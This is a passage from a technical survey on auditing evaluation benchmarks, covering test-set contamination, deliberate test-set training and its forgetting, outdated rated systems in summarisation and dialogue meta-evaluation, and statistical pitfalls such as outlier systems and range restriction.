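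MetricX, a learned metric, showed the same general pattern as BLEU, so the results don't depend on BLEU alone. But the experiment used only one random starting point and one data order for each model size, and scores for a single direction fluctuated between checkpoints, so differences of a point or less in the table could easily be noise. The effect also may not keep growing in models larger than 8B.

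### Leaks that cross translation directions

A leaked translation pair can also inflate scores in directions the model never trained on. FLORES contains the same sentences in about 200 languages, so a model trained on its English–Tamil pairs has also seen the Tamil references for French to Tamil. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Bloomz, a model with about seven billion parameters whose documented fine-tuning data include FLORES. The study compared Bloomz with Llama 3.1 8B on every pairing of 15 languages.

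On FLORES, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero from English into those three, so almost all of its FLORES score for them must be inflation. Bloomz also scored above 10 BLEU when translating from Ewe and Maori, which it had not trained on, into a few of the memorised languages.

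The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages until it had memorised much of the data. BLEU rose in most directions between two non-English languages, by up to 16 points. But COMET, a learned metric based on meaning, fell in nearly all directions. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model reproduced some references from memory and translated the other sentences worse than before.

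This is consistent with the weak effect of references alone in the WMT experiment, because Llama had learned each reference together with an English source. A French sentence with the same meaning seems to be close enough to that source to trigger the memorised reference. An auditor who finds one direction of a multilingual test set in the training data should therefore treat every direction into the same target language as exposed. Deliberately fine-tuning a model to memorise test data is an extreme case, though, and a leak through an ordinary web crawl would probably have a smaller effect.

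Tan and colleagues also replaced names in the source sentences. Bloomz's BLEU fell by 5 to 10 points when they changed one name per sentence and by 10 to 20 when they changed all of them. But the references still contained the old names, so even a model that had never seen the test data would lose points. Llama lost about 5 points on average in the first case and about 10 in the second. Only the difference between the two models' losses is evidence of memorisation, and it is much smaller than Bloomz's total loss.

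### Controlled leaks in summarisation

No controlled experiment appears to have measured how much a leak raises a current large model's score on news summaries. The closest is *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), in which Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, with and without CNN/DailyMail's test set in their training data. ROUGE-1 averaged 24.8 for the clean models, 26.8 for those trained on the test articles alone and 28.8 for those trained on the articles paired with their summaries.

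That study had no fresh test, so its four-point gain mixes inflation with real learning. The effect also depended on the metric. As the number of copies rose to 20, ROUGE kept improving, while the learned metric UniEval rose and then fell.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, used a different control. They trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on a test set and another on the same amount of unseen material from the same dataset, then fine-tuned both on the ordinary training split. The two copies generally scored about the same on XSum, SAMSum and CNN/DailyMail, so by this measure the inflation was close to zero. A copy trained on only the reference summaries before fine-tuning did worse than one that was only fine-tuned.

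The fine-tuning may have hidden the leak's effect. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied leaks in programming tasks, including writing a short description of a piece of code. Without fine-tuning, a small GPT-2 model that had seen the test pairs scored 18% to 36% higher on BLEU than one that had not. After fine-tuning on a large training set, the difference was no longer significant.

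They also tested two larger models, LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, on pairs of code and comments from the models' published training data. For comparison, they tested the models on the same pairs with functions and variables renamed. BLEU and ROUGE-L were 6.5% to 18.4% higher, in relative terms, on the original pairs. For example, StarCoder's BLEU for Java was 11.6 on the originals and 9.9 on the altered versions. The difference was not significant when a model had seen only the code.

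These results match the translation study's finding that pairs matter most. The size of the effect is less certain because each group contained only 100 functions, and the altered names may be less natural, which would make the comparison set harder. A short code comment is also easier to memorise than a summary of several sentences.

### Deliberate training on test sets

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test sets to see what a dishonest developer could gain. Gaperon is a family of open French-English models. The final training stage of its "Garlic" versions included some data from benchmark test sets, mostly multiple-choice questions.

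The smaller models gained less than one might expect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 39.1% in the 1.5B model, from 54.9% to 59.2% in the 8B model and from 55.9% to 70.9% in the 24B model. This fits the finding that larger models benefit more from a leak, although the three models had also trained on different amounts of data.

The researchers varied the share of test data in the 8B model's training mix. The model matched the average score of Qwen 2 7B, a competitor, only when that share reached 16%. With the highest shares, the model went through the test data several hundred times and still didn't answer every question correctly. The researchers think that the ordinary text in the mix prevented complete memorisation. Above 75%, the model memorised the questions, but its scores collapsed if the test prompt differed slightly from the training format.

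Scores also rose on some benchmarks that the researchers had kept out of the training mix. With 16% test data, the 8B model's accuracy on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, its accuracy hardly changed. Subtracting the CareQA gain from the ARC-Challenge gain would give a large negative inflation, which makes no sense as an estimate of the leak's effect. The fresh test therefore has to measure the same ability as the leaked one, in the same format.

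Meanwhile, the 8B model's writing got worse. An LLM judge rated its continuations of short stories, and the marks for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point as the share of test data rose from zero to 50%. The mark for grammar stayed about the same.

### Fresh replicas when no clean model exists

An outside auditor almost never has a clean version of the model. The inflation formula can be rearranged to show what is missing:

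inflation = (L₁ − F₁) − (L₀ − F₀)

The auditor can measure the first difference by giving the exposed model both tests. The second difference is the gap a clean model would show, or how much easier the leaked test is than the fresh one. A fresh replica is a new test built to follow the original procedure as closely as possible, so that this second difference is zero.

The best-known example is GSM1k, a replica of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Researchers at Scale AI created it in 2024, using new problems that people wrote to match the originals in style and difficulty. Several models did noticeably worse on the replica, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both. These results now mainly illustrate the method, since the models are long out of date and GSM1k is no longer new.

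The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the replica is harder or easier than the original test. In the WMT experiment, the clean 8B model scored 31.0 BLEU for English to German on the 2023 test and 24.0 on the 2024 test. An auditor who treated the 2024 test as a replica would have attributed seven points of the 2023 score to a leak, although the model had not trained on either test. For Czech to Ukrainian, the clean model scored 2.2 points higher on the 2024 test, which would have hidden a small leak.

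One way to check whether the replica is as hard as the original benchmark is to test models that finished training before the original came out. If they also do worse on the replica, it is probably harder. For summarisation, the new references also need to match the old ones in length and style, because ROUGE scores would otherwise change even if the summaries were equally good.

Changing the original items takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the difficulty closer to the original. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, their contaminated models solved no more than 0.04% of them, about the same as clean models, so all of the gain had come from memorisation. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and could barely do mathematics, so a capable model's score would fall less.

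A reworded item can also trigger a memorised answer. Tan and colleagues had Llama translate Portuguese sentences from FLORES into other languages, then gave Bloomz these translations in place of the original source sentences. Bloomz still scored above 60 BLEU when translating into Tamil from five of these languages. An unchanged score on reworded items is therefore weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

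ConTAM doesn't need a replica, but differences in difficulty between leaked and other questions can distort its estimate too. In a similar comparison, Godey and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B was 6.2 points more accurate on MMLU questions that appeared in its training data than on the others. But on the same split, the gap was 6.4 points for EuroLLM 9B and 6.2 for an 8B Gaperon model from before the deliberate leak. The questions in OLMo 2's training data may simply be easier, or they may have leaked into the other two models' training data as well.

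Comparing models gives a rough estimate of how much a leak raises a score. Godey and colleagues did this with the WikiHow items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text. OLMo 2 1B scored 4.3 points higher on the items with an exact match in its training data than on the WikiHow items as a whole. For seven other models, the gap was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. This suggests that the leak gave OLMo 2 an advantage of about two to four points, or more if the other models had seen the same pages. Unlike the Benchleaking adjusted score, this estimate doesn't count every leaked item as wrong.

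Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising a language model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, disrupts recitation. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little or no contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long answers, since one wrong word can throw the model off the memorised text. An unusually steep fall compared with similar models would be a reason to suspect recitation, though nobody seems to have tested this on large models or on summaries.

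### Leaks that a model forgets

The effect of a leak can also fade if enough new training data follows it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated the questions 4 to 144 times and held out 10,000 others for comparison. They measured the amount of training against a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

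When the models trained for just that long, the leaks raised scores substantially. The 1.6B model correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. In another experiment, a 124-million-parameter model saw the questions early and then trained on new text for five times the rule-of-thumb amount. By the end, it did no better on the leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the unseen ones.

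New text was needed to erase the memory completely. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of it remained. As in the translation study, the effects of leaks persisted most when the leaks were spread evenly through training.

They also leaked four benchmarks into a partly trained OLMo 7B, showing it each question four times. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of this gain, and on two of the benchmarks its score no longer differed significantly from the clean model's. Most current models train for far longer than the rule of thumb, so a few copies of a test item seen early in pretraining may have little effect on the final score.

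Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update from step s that remains at step t is

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) · (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − γₜλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for models they couldn't afford to train. By this estimate, OLMo 7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

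*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same benchmark questions and found similar forgetting. But at the end, the model still had a significant advantage on the questions it had seen 144 times and on those with the fewest repetitions, though not on those in between. The researchers suspect that this pattern reflects differences between the groups of questions, a problem that also affects replicas, rather than a lasting leak.

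Both studies measured forgetting on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly with only a slight preference for the right option. Reproducing a whole summary or translation requires a more exact memory, which may fade sooner. Still, in the WMT experiment, German–English scores stayed above the clean model's long after an early leak.

Forgetting also does little to reduce the effect of leaks near the end of pretraining, because the model sees little new text afterward. The experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that score inflation can also persist after later reinforcement learning.

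## Checking whether the rated systems are out of date

A meta-evaluation benchmark can be free of leaks and still mislead, because the texts that people once rated may not resemble those that models write now. An auditor can check in four steps whether this matters for a particular evaluator:

1. List every system that wrote a rated text, with its year. Human-written texts get their own entry.
2. Sort the systems into generations by how they were built as well as by date, because two systems from the same year can make very different mistakes.
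3. Recompute the evaluator's agreement with people separately within each generation.
4. Check, for each rated quality, how much the ratings still vary among the newest systems.

The third step often leaves little data. In SummEval, the newest generation would include BART, Pegasus and T5. If a generation has only three systems, a rank correlation within one article can take only four values when there are no ties (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). A simpler measure is the number of pairs of summaries that the evaluator and the raters put in the same order. Three systems and 100 articles give at most 300 pairs, so the auditor should also resample whole articles to see how much the result could vary by chance.

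### Early warnings in summarisation

Researchers noticed the problem before large language models became the usual way to summarise text. They had usually tested metrics on human ratings from TAC 2008 and TAC 2009, two shared tasks to which teams submitted summarisers. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) pointed out that newer summarisers scored higher than most of these submissions, so nobody knew how the metrics behaved on summaries of this higher quality.

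Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, to produce summaries that scored well on each of five metrics. This gave 160,523 summaries of the TAC topics, and Peyrard kept those that beat a simple baseline, LexRank, on at least one metric. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the old human-rated summaries but −0.19 on the high-scoring ones. Even between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both work on pairs of adjacent words, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

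The new summaries had no human ratings, so the experiment compares the metrics only with one another. It can't show which metric was wrong, but two metrics that rank the same summaries in opposite orders can't both match human judgement.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis and explained the result differently. They divided the scoring range into equal thirds. On TAC, tau between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 was 0.67 over the full range, 0.28 in the bottom third, 0.28 in the middle third and 0.46 in the top third. The metrics disagreed within any narrow band, probably because summaries of similar quality are hard to rank, whether they are good or bad.

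Peyrard considered this objection. The high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the scoring range and the human-rated ones 35%, so width alone didn't seem to explain the difference. The difference may come partly from Peyrard's method, which favoured summaries on which the metrics disagree. The algorithm optimised each summary for a single metric, and a summary qualified if it did well on at least one metric, however badly it did on the others.

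A low correlation in the newest generation of systems doesn't prove that the evaluator fails on modern text, because the newest texts may just be closer together in quality. Bhandari and colleagues recommend comparing score ranges of equal width. An auditor can do the same by choosing older texts whose human ratings are as close together as those of the newest texts.

The same researchers also collected new human ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). They gathered summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 systems that were strong at the time. They split each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which of these facts each system's summary conveyed. The resulting collection, RealSumm, is one of those that researchers later pasted into ChatGPT.

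On TAC, MoverScore and JS-2 had correlated best with human judgments. On the new data, their correlation was only about 0.1 when they ranked extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article. ROUGE-2 did best overall. The TAC results would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a metric for the newer systems.

The age of the systems isn't the only possible cause of the difference between the TAC and CNN/DailyMail results. Each TAC summary covers several documents and has several references, while each CNN/DailyMail summary covers one article and has one reference. Judging summaries by how many facts they share with that reference may also favour a metric that counts shared words. Agreement with human scores also didn't always fall when only the best systems were compared. ROUGE-2 correlated negatively with human scores among the top TAC 2009 systems, but among the newer abstractive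 systems, which write their own sentences, it stayed highly correlated no matter how few of the top systems were included.

### AggreFact's three generations

The clearest example of an audit by generation is AggreFact, which Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. It tests evaluators that decide whether an article supports everything in its summary. The researchers combined nine collections of human annotations, including SummEval, and removed duplicates. They then sorted the summaries into three groups:

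- old systems, such as the pointer-generator network, most of them from before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models;
- early transformer systems, such as BERTSum and GPT-2;
- the best fine-tuned systems of the time, BART, PEGASUS and T5.

They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that the evaluator accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%, even if nearly all the summaries are faithful. The evaluators QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the article with those found in the summary. The two SummaC versions check whether the article's sentences imply the summary's sentences. The ChatGPT evaluators prompt the model for a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

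| Evaluator | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, early transformer | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, old | XSum, early transformer | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
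| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM in the table), all nine evaluators did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest, by about 13 points on average. QAFactEval was narrowly the best on the oldest summaries but fell to 61.6% on the newest. That put it behind QuestEval, which had been the weakest on the oldest summaries but lost only 1.5 points. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to obvious faults in the old summaries, such as repetition, which make errors easier to detect.

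A score for the whole benchmark hides this, because old systems wrote 2,166 of the 3,100 CNN/DailyMail test summaries. If we weight QAFactEval's three results by the number of summaries, the average is 75.6%, which is 14 points above its accuracy on the newest group. A new evaluator could raise that average considerably just by catching more of the mistakes that newer systems no longer make.

XSum shows no such pattern. Of the eight evaluators with results for all three XSum groups, six did better on the newest summaries than on the oldest. XSum's one-sentence summaries rephrase the article heavily and contain more errors, so they were probably hard to check from the start. An auditor can't assume that old outputs are easy to check, so they have to compare evaluators' results on old and new outputs for each dataset they audit.

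The size of the CNN/DailyMail drop is also uncertain. Most of these evaluators give a score, and a summary counts as unfaithful if it scores below a chosen threshold. The figures in the table use a separate threshold for each source dataset and generation, chosen on a validation set. When the researchers used one threshold for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, and SummaC-Conv's fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. QAFactEval still does much worse than its 80.3% on old systems, but how the evaluators rank on the newest systems depends heavily on the threshold.

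Different teams also annotated different generations of systems, which complicates the comparison. The researchers found 100 summaries that two source datasets had labelled differently, and corrected the labels by hand. If a strict team rated the new systems and a lenient one rated the old, the comparison would partly measure the teams' strictness. It is safest to compare generations within one annotation project, or at least to have the same people re-rate a sample from each.

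The newest systems in AggreFact are now old. Tang and colleagues recommended adding summaries by large language models and called for "living" benchmarks that researchers update as summarisers improve.

### Dialogue benchmarks built on older chatbots

Benchmarks for dialogue evaluators were even more visibly out of date. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) listed the systems rated in four benchmarks that researchers were using to test LLM judges.

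| Benchmark | Systems behind the rated responses |
|---|---|
| USR | LSTM and other recurrent networks, a memory network, small transformers |
| FED | Meena and Mitsuku |
| DSTC10 | LSTM, HRED, BlenderBot, DialoGPT, T5 and GPT-3 |
| DSTC11 | Many of the DSTC10 responses, plus GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, BlenderBot 3 and others |

LSTMs are a type of neural network that was common before transformers. Only one of the reviewed judges had been tested on DSTC11, the only test set with responses from ChatGPT.

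An example from FED shows how much easier the old responses are to judge. In a conversation about helping clients online, Mitsuku was asked what kind of service it provided and replied, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this reply 2 out of 5 for relevance, but gave 5 to the answers Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B wrote to the same question. All three got 5 for fluency.

Mendonça and colleagues then had three members of their laboratory rate 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection written by GPT-3.5. None of them found a fluency fault. The GPT-4 judges scored between 97% and 100% for fluency, but these scores don't measure their ability to judge fluency, since a program that called every dialogue fluent would have scored 100%.

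There were faults for the judges to find in the other qualities. With three different prompts, GPT-4's ratings of overall quality had a Spearman correlation of about 0.38 with the human average. The correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 for coherence, meaning that the dialogue doesn't contradict itself, and 0.34 to 0.43 for common sense. For these three qualities, the human raters agreed much better, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.74 between individual ratings and the average.

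The experiment is small, and most of the dialogues were coherent and sensible, so a few cases could change the correlations a lot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date, and a current model may be a better judge. But anyone can repeat the method with a current model, and 100 dialogues were enough to show that one of the standard questions had become useless.

### Evaluators on summaries by large language models

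In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human annotations for summaries by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The final set has 660 summaries of 66 short passages. The best evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 57.7% balanced accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 56.3%.

We can't measure ageing by comparing these figures with AggreFact's, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which five popular evaluators disagreed and left out obvious errors that those evaluators could already detect. This selection lowers the scores of those five evaluators in particular, but it doesn't fully explain the result, since three versions of MiniCheck, which weren't used in the selection, scored only between 50.5% and 55.0%.

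A later paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9% on FaithBench with a prompting method called FaithJudge. That is far above every evaluator in the original test, so the annotations aren't too noisy for an evaluator to match.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for shortcuts that automatic evaluators rely on. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as how many words the summary shares with the source. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six evaluators did best on the easy cases, and even the more robust ones did poorly on the hard cases. Most of the test data consisted of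 summaries by large language models.

They also edited summaries that contained a known error. Adding a random sentence from the source raised most evaluators' scores, often by as much as having a person correct the error. The added sentences had little effect on a GPT-4o mini judge's scores, but its judgments depended partly on its prior knowledge. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with general knowledge, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted it.

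An auditor can make both kinds of edit, corrections and padding, to a current model's summaries without collecting a full set of ratings. Someone only has to find and correct some errors. The evaluator should then score each corrected summary higher than the original, and padding the original should raise its score only a little.

An evaluator's training data can be out of date too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. Each judge saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The study used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions, so it did not use human ratings.

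Write A(s, t) for the accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group s and tested on answers from group t. The experiment gives two useful differences:

- change on newer answers = A(old, new) − A(old, old)
- gain from retraining = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

On the mathematics problems, all three judge models did worse on newer answers under all three training methods. This alone doesn't show that the training data was out of date, because a strong model's wrong answers may be harder for any judge to spot. Comparing the original judge with a retrained one avoids this problem, since both assess the same answers. Retraining always improved the results, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge. Training an existing judge further on newer answers achieved much of the same improvement.

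For a fine-tuned judge, the list of systems should therefore include those that wrote its training examples. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for summaries, which have no single correct answer, or for a general model not specially trained as a judge.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models from 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5. Crowd workers and the same five models ranked the six summaries of each source, with each model's ranking of its own summary left out. Human summaries beat those of the individual models in 66% to 90% of comparisons when crowd workers judged, and in 70% to 95% when the models did.

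The judges and the people agreed on the broad result, which is encouraging. But a judge could reach that result by recognising one large difference between human and machine writing, so the agreement doesn't show that the judge can rank the five models correctly, which is what most users want. The models' rankings also changed from one dataset to another.

### Errors that have changed in kind

Old ratings can stop being useful for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. One is that current systems make different kinds of errors from the systems that were rated. In that case, the auditor needs to collect and annotate new outputs, because reanalyzing the old ones can't reveal errors they don't contain.

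AggreFact offers only modest evidence that the broad types of error have changed. Tang and colleagues separated extrinsic errors, which add something that isn't in the article, from intrinsic ones, which misrepresent what is there. On CNN/DailyMail, extrinsic errors made up about half of the total, and their share fell slightly from older to newer systems. On XSum, their share held steady at 70%. The errors seem to have changed more in how easy they are to notice, which these categories don't record.

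A model may add a statement that isn't in the source but is true and helpful, and a simple label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" handles such additions poorly. FaithBench's annotators called them "benign" and used "questionable" for cases on which readers might reasonably differ. In 21.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. Agreement among the annotators was 0.68 when they only had to separate unwanted errors from acceptable text, and 0.58 when they could also answer "questionable". Testing an evaluator on older yes-or-no labels doesn't show whether its designers drew the line between unwanted errors and acceptable text where users want it.

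To check for such a change, the same people should label the errors in a sample of old and new outputs using one set of categories. Comparing labels from separate projects is unreliable because they can differ even for the same system. In AggreFact, one source dataset recorded mainly intrinsic errors in BART's XSum summaries, while another recorded more extrinsic ones.

### Qualities that no longer vary

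The qualities that raters judge can also become outdated, as fluency did for the SODA dialogues. If every text gets nearly the same score for a quality, an evaluator's agreement with people on that quality depends mostly on chance.

*References Matter* (2025) provides ratings that make this easy to check. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, such as interviews and travel guides, on SummEval's four qualities, using its scale of 1 to 5. Four language models wrote summaries of the documents, and people wrote another five for each document.

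| Quality | Lowest model average | Highest model average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.42 (GPT-4o) | 4.75 (Claude 3.5) | 4.54 |
| Consistency | 4.14 (Llama 3 3B) | 4.61 (GPT-4o) | 4.48 |
| Fluency | 4.68 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 4.82 (Claude 3.5) | 4.70 |
| Relevance | 4.07 (GPT-4o) | 4.26 (Claude 3.5) | 4.22 |

The fluency averages differ by only 0.14 points, although the models range from a small open one to the best commercial ones of 2024. The gap in consistency is 0.47, which is still enough to tell the models apart. An auditor using these ratings could drop fluency, or report it only as a minimum requirement, and concentrate on consistency.

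Reference-based metrics had little or no correlation with these ratings. This may be partly because the model averages all lie between 4.07 and 4.82, which left only small differences to detect. Bhandari and colleagues' results for narrow score ranges suggest the same thing.

Ratings can lack variation for reasons other than age. In SummEval, the experts gave most summaries top marks for consistency, even though the systems were old. The raters or the instructions may have been too lenient, or the articles too easy, so it is worth trying harder inputs and a more detailed scale before dropping a quality. For dialogue evaluation, Mendonça and colleagues suggest replacing fluency and relevance with coherence and common sense, because newer chatbots still made mistakes on the latter two.

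### References that may be a poor standard

Metrics such as ROUGE can penalise a summary for being better than its reference. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older fine-tuned systems, even though GPT-3's ranked lower on ROUGE. Unlike GPT-3, the fine-tuned systems had learned to imitate the style of the references.

Human references still score higher than recent language models on some measures. In *References Matter*, raters scored the language models slightly above the human summaries in most cases. But Liu and colleagues found that human summaries beat every one of their 2026 models on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the references on coherence.

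The studies used very different material. Liu and colleagues included long Chinese fiction, videos of academic talks, sets of news articles and European legal texts, where it is hard to choose and combine the right information. They also recruited more raters, who judged separate qualities as well as giving an overall ranking. Some of their references came from specialists and others from crowd workers, so it is difficult to say what a reference needs to beat a current model.

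They also tested whether contamination might explain the result. When they commissioned new human summaries that no model could have trained on, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. This makes sense if some models had seen the old references, since that would have helped only the models.

An evaluator can count correct references as wrong, because human writers often add background that isn't in the source. On a dataset of popular science articles, the references scored below the average model when the evaluator checked claims against the source alone, but above it when the evaluator could also use outside knowledge. When the instructions invite explanation, checking only against the source penalises writers for following them.

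A reference's age matters less than how and why somebody wrote it. The bullet points in CNN/DailyMail, for example, were weak from the start. The best check is to mix the references with the systems' outputs, without labels, and have people rate every text on each quality. If the references score lower than the outputs on coherence but higher on informativeness, the auditor can still use them to check which facts a summary contains, but shouldn't treat similarity to them as a sign of good writing.

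Scores based on a single reference can be unreliable even if the reference is good. *References Matter* scored each human summary in SummEval against the other human summaries of the same article. The best and worst ROUGE-1 scores for an article differed by about 35 points on average, compared with less than 20 points between the best and worst systems. For ROUGE and BLEU, choosing another equally plausible reference often changed the ranking of the systems. Metrics based on meaning were more stable, and agreement with human judgments tended to improve with more references. SummEval has 11 references for each article, so tests of reference-based metrics on it don't have to rely on a single reference.

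### Using old outputs to test for gross errors

Defenders of the older benchmarks can reply that an evaluator still has to recognise bad text. If it misses a repeated sentence or a plain contradiction in a summary from 2018, nobody should trust it to find subtler faults. The old collections also contain many such errors and were expensive to annotate.

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) supports a version of this argument. It recommends testing a metric first on significant errors, such as ones researchers insert into human-written summaries, and only then on human ratings of systems of varying quality. The tester knows exactly where inserted errors are, but real outputs from old systems contain errors that nobody would think to insert.

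There is also little reason to expect an up-to-date evaluator to fail an old test just because the test is old. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, judges trained on newer answers did about as well on older answers as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes better. Performance dropped more when judges trained on older answers were tested on newer ones.

But the reply justifies using old outputs only to reject evaluators. QAFactEval scored highest on AggreFact's oldest CNN/DailyMail summaries but close to the middle on the newest group. Old outputs therefore work best as a pass-or-fail test. The auditor sets a minimum share of gross errors that an evaluator must catch, reports that result separately, and chooses among the evaluators that pass by how well they agree with people on current outputs.

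## Checking whether an evaluator can separate strong systems

An evaluator that catches the gross errors in old outputs may still be unable to rank current models, whose outputs may all be good. Its reported agreement with people can hide this, because most meta-evaluation benchmarks mix weak and strong systems, and the easy comparisons between them raise the overall agreement score.

### How one weak system raises agreement

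Suppose five strong translation systems have average human ratings of 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88, and an evaluator gives them 71, 74, 72, 70 and 73. The two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Now add a sixth system that people rate at 60 and the evaluator scores at 50.

| Measure of agreement | Five strong systems | With the weak system added |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.00 | 0.43 |
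| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

Adding the sixth system does not make the evaluator better at ranking the five strong ones. Pearson's correlation rises most because it uses the size of the gaps between scores. The measures based on order also rise because the sixth system adds five pairs that are easy to rank.

In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn used real translation systems to show that Pearson's correlation is highly sensitive to outlier systems. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), this finding led other researchers to propose pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that an evaluator puts in the same order as people do. The WMT competition later adopted a refined version of this measure.

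To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme systems hardly affect. For a system with human rating h, they computed

z = |h − median| / (1.483 · MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the ratings from their own median. They removed systems with z above 2.5. In the example, the median is 85.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so the weak system has a z of about 11 and no other system exceeds 1.2.

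Mathur and colleagues found that correlations computed on only a few systems, typically four or five, gave unreliable conclusions, as *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) notes. With five systems, even a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. A drop in correlation when only the top few systems remain, as in WMT's 2019 results, is therefore unreliable evidence that metrics fail on the best systems in particular.

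### How much of a fall is statistical

Agreement can also fall without any outliers, because the same random error matters more when the texts are close in quality. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation over a wide range of quality, the expected correlation over a narrower range is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of quality in the narrower set divided by that in the wider set. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, r′ is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. An evaluator can therefore drop from 0.8 to 0.47 without becoming any noisier.

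The formula follows from treating an evaluator's score as a linear function of quality plus random error. The share of the score's variance that comes from quality is r². Narrowing the range of quality multiplies the quality part of the variance by u² and leaves the error part unchanged, which gives the new share, r′².

This requires several assumptions:

- the relation between score and quality is a straight line with the same slope in both sets;
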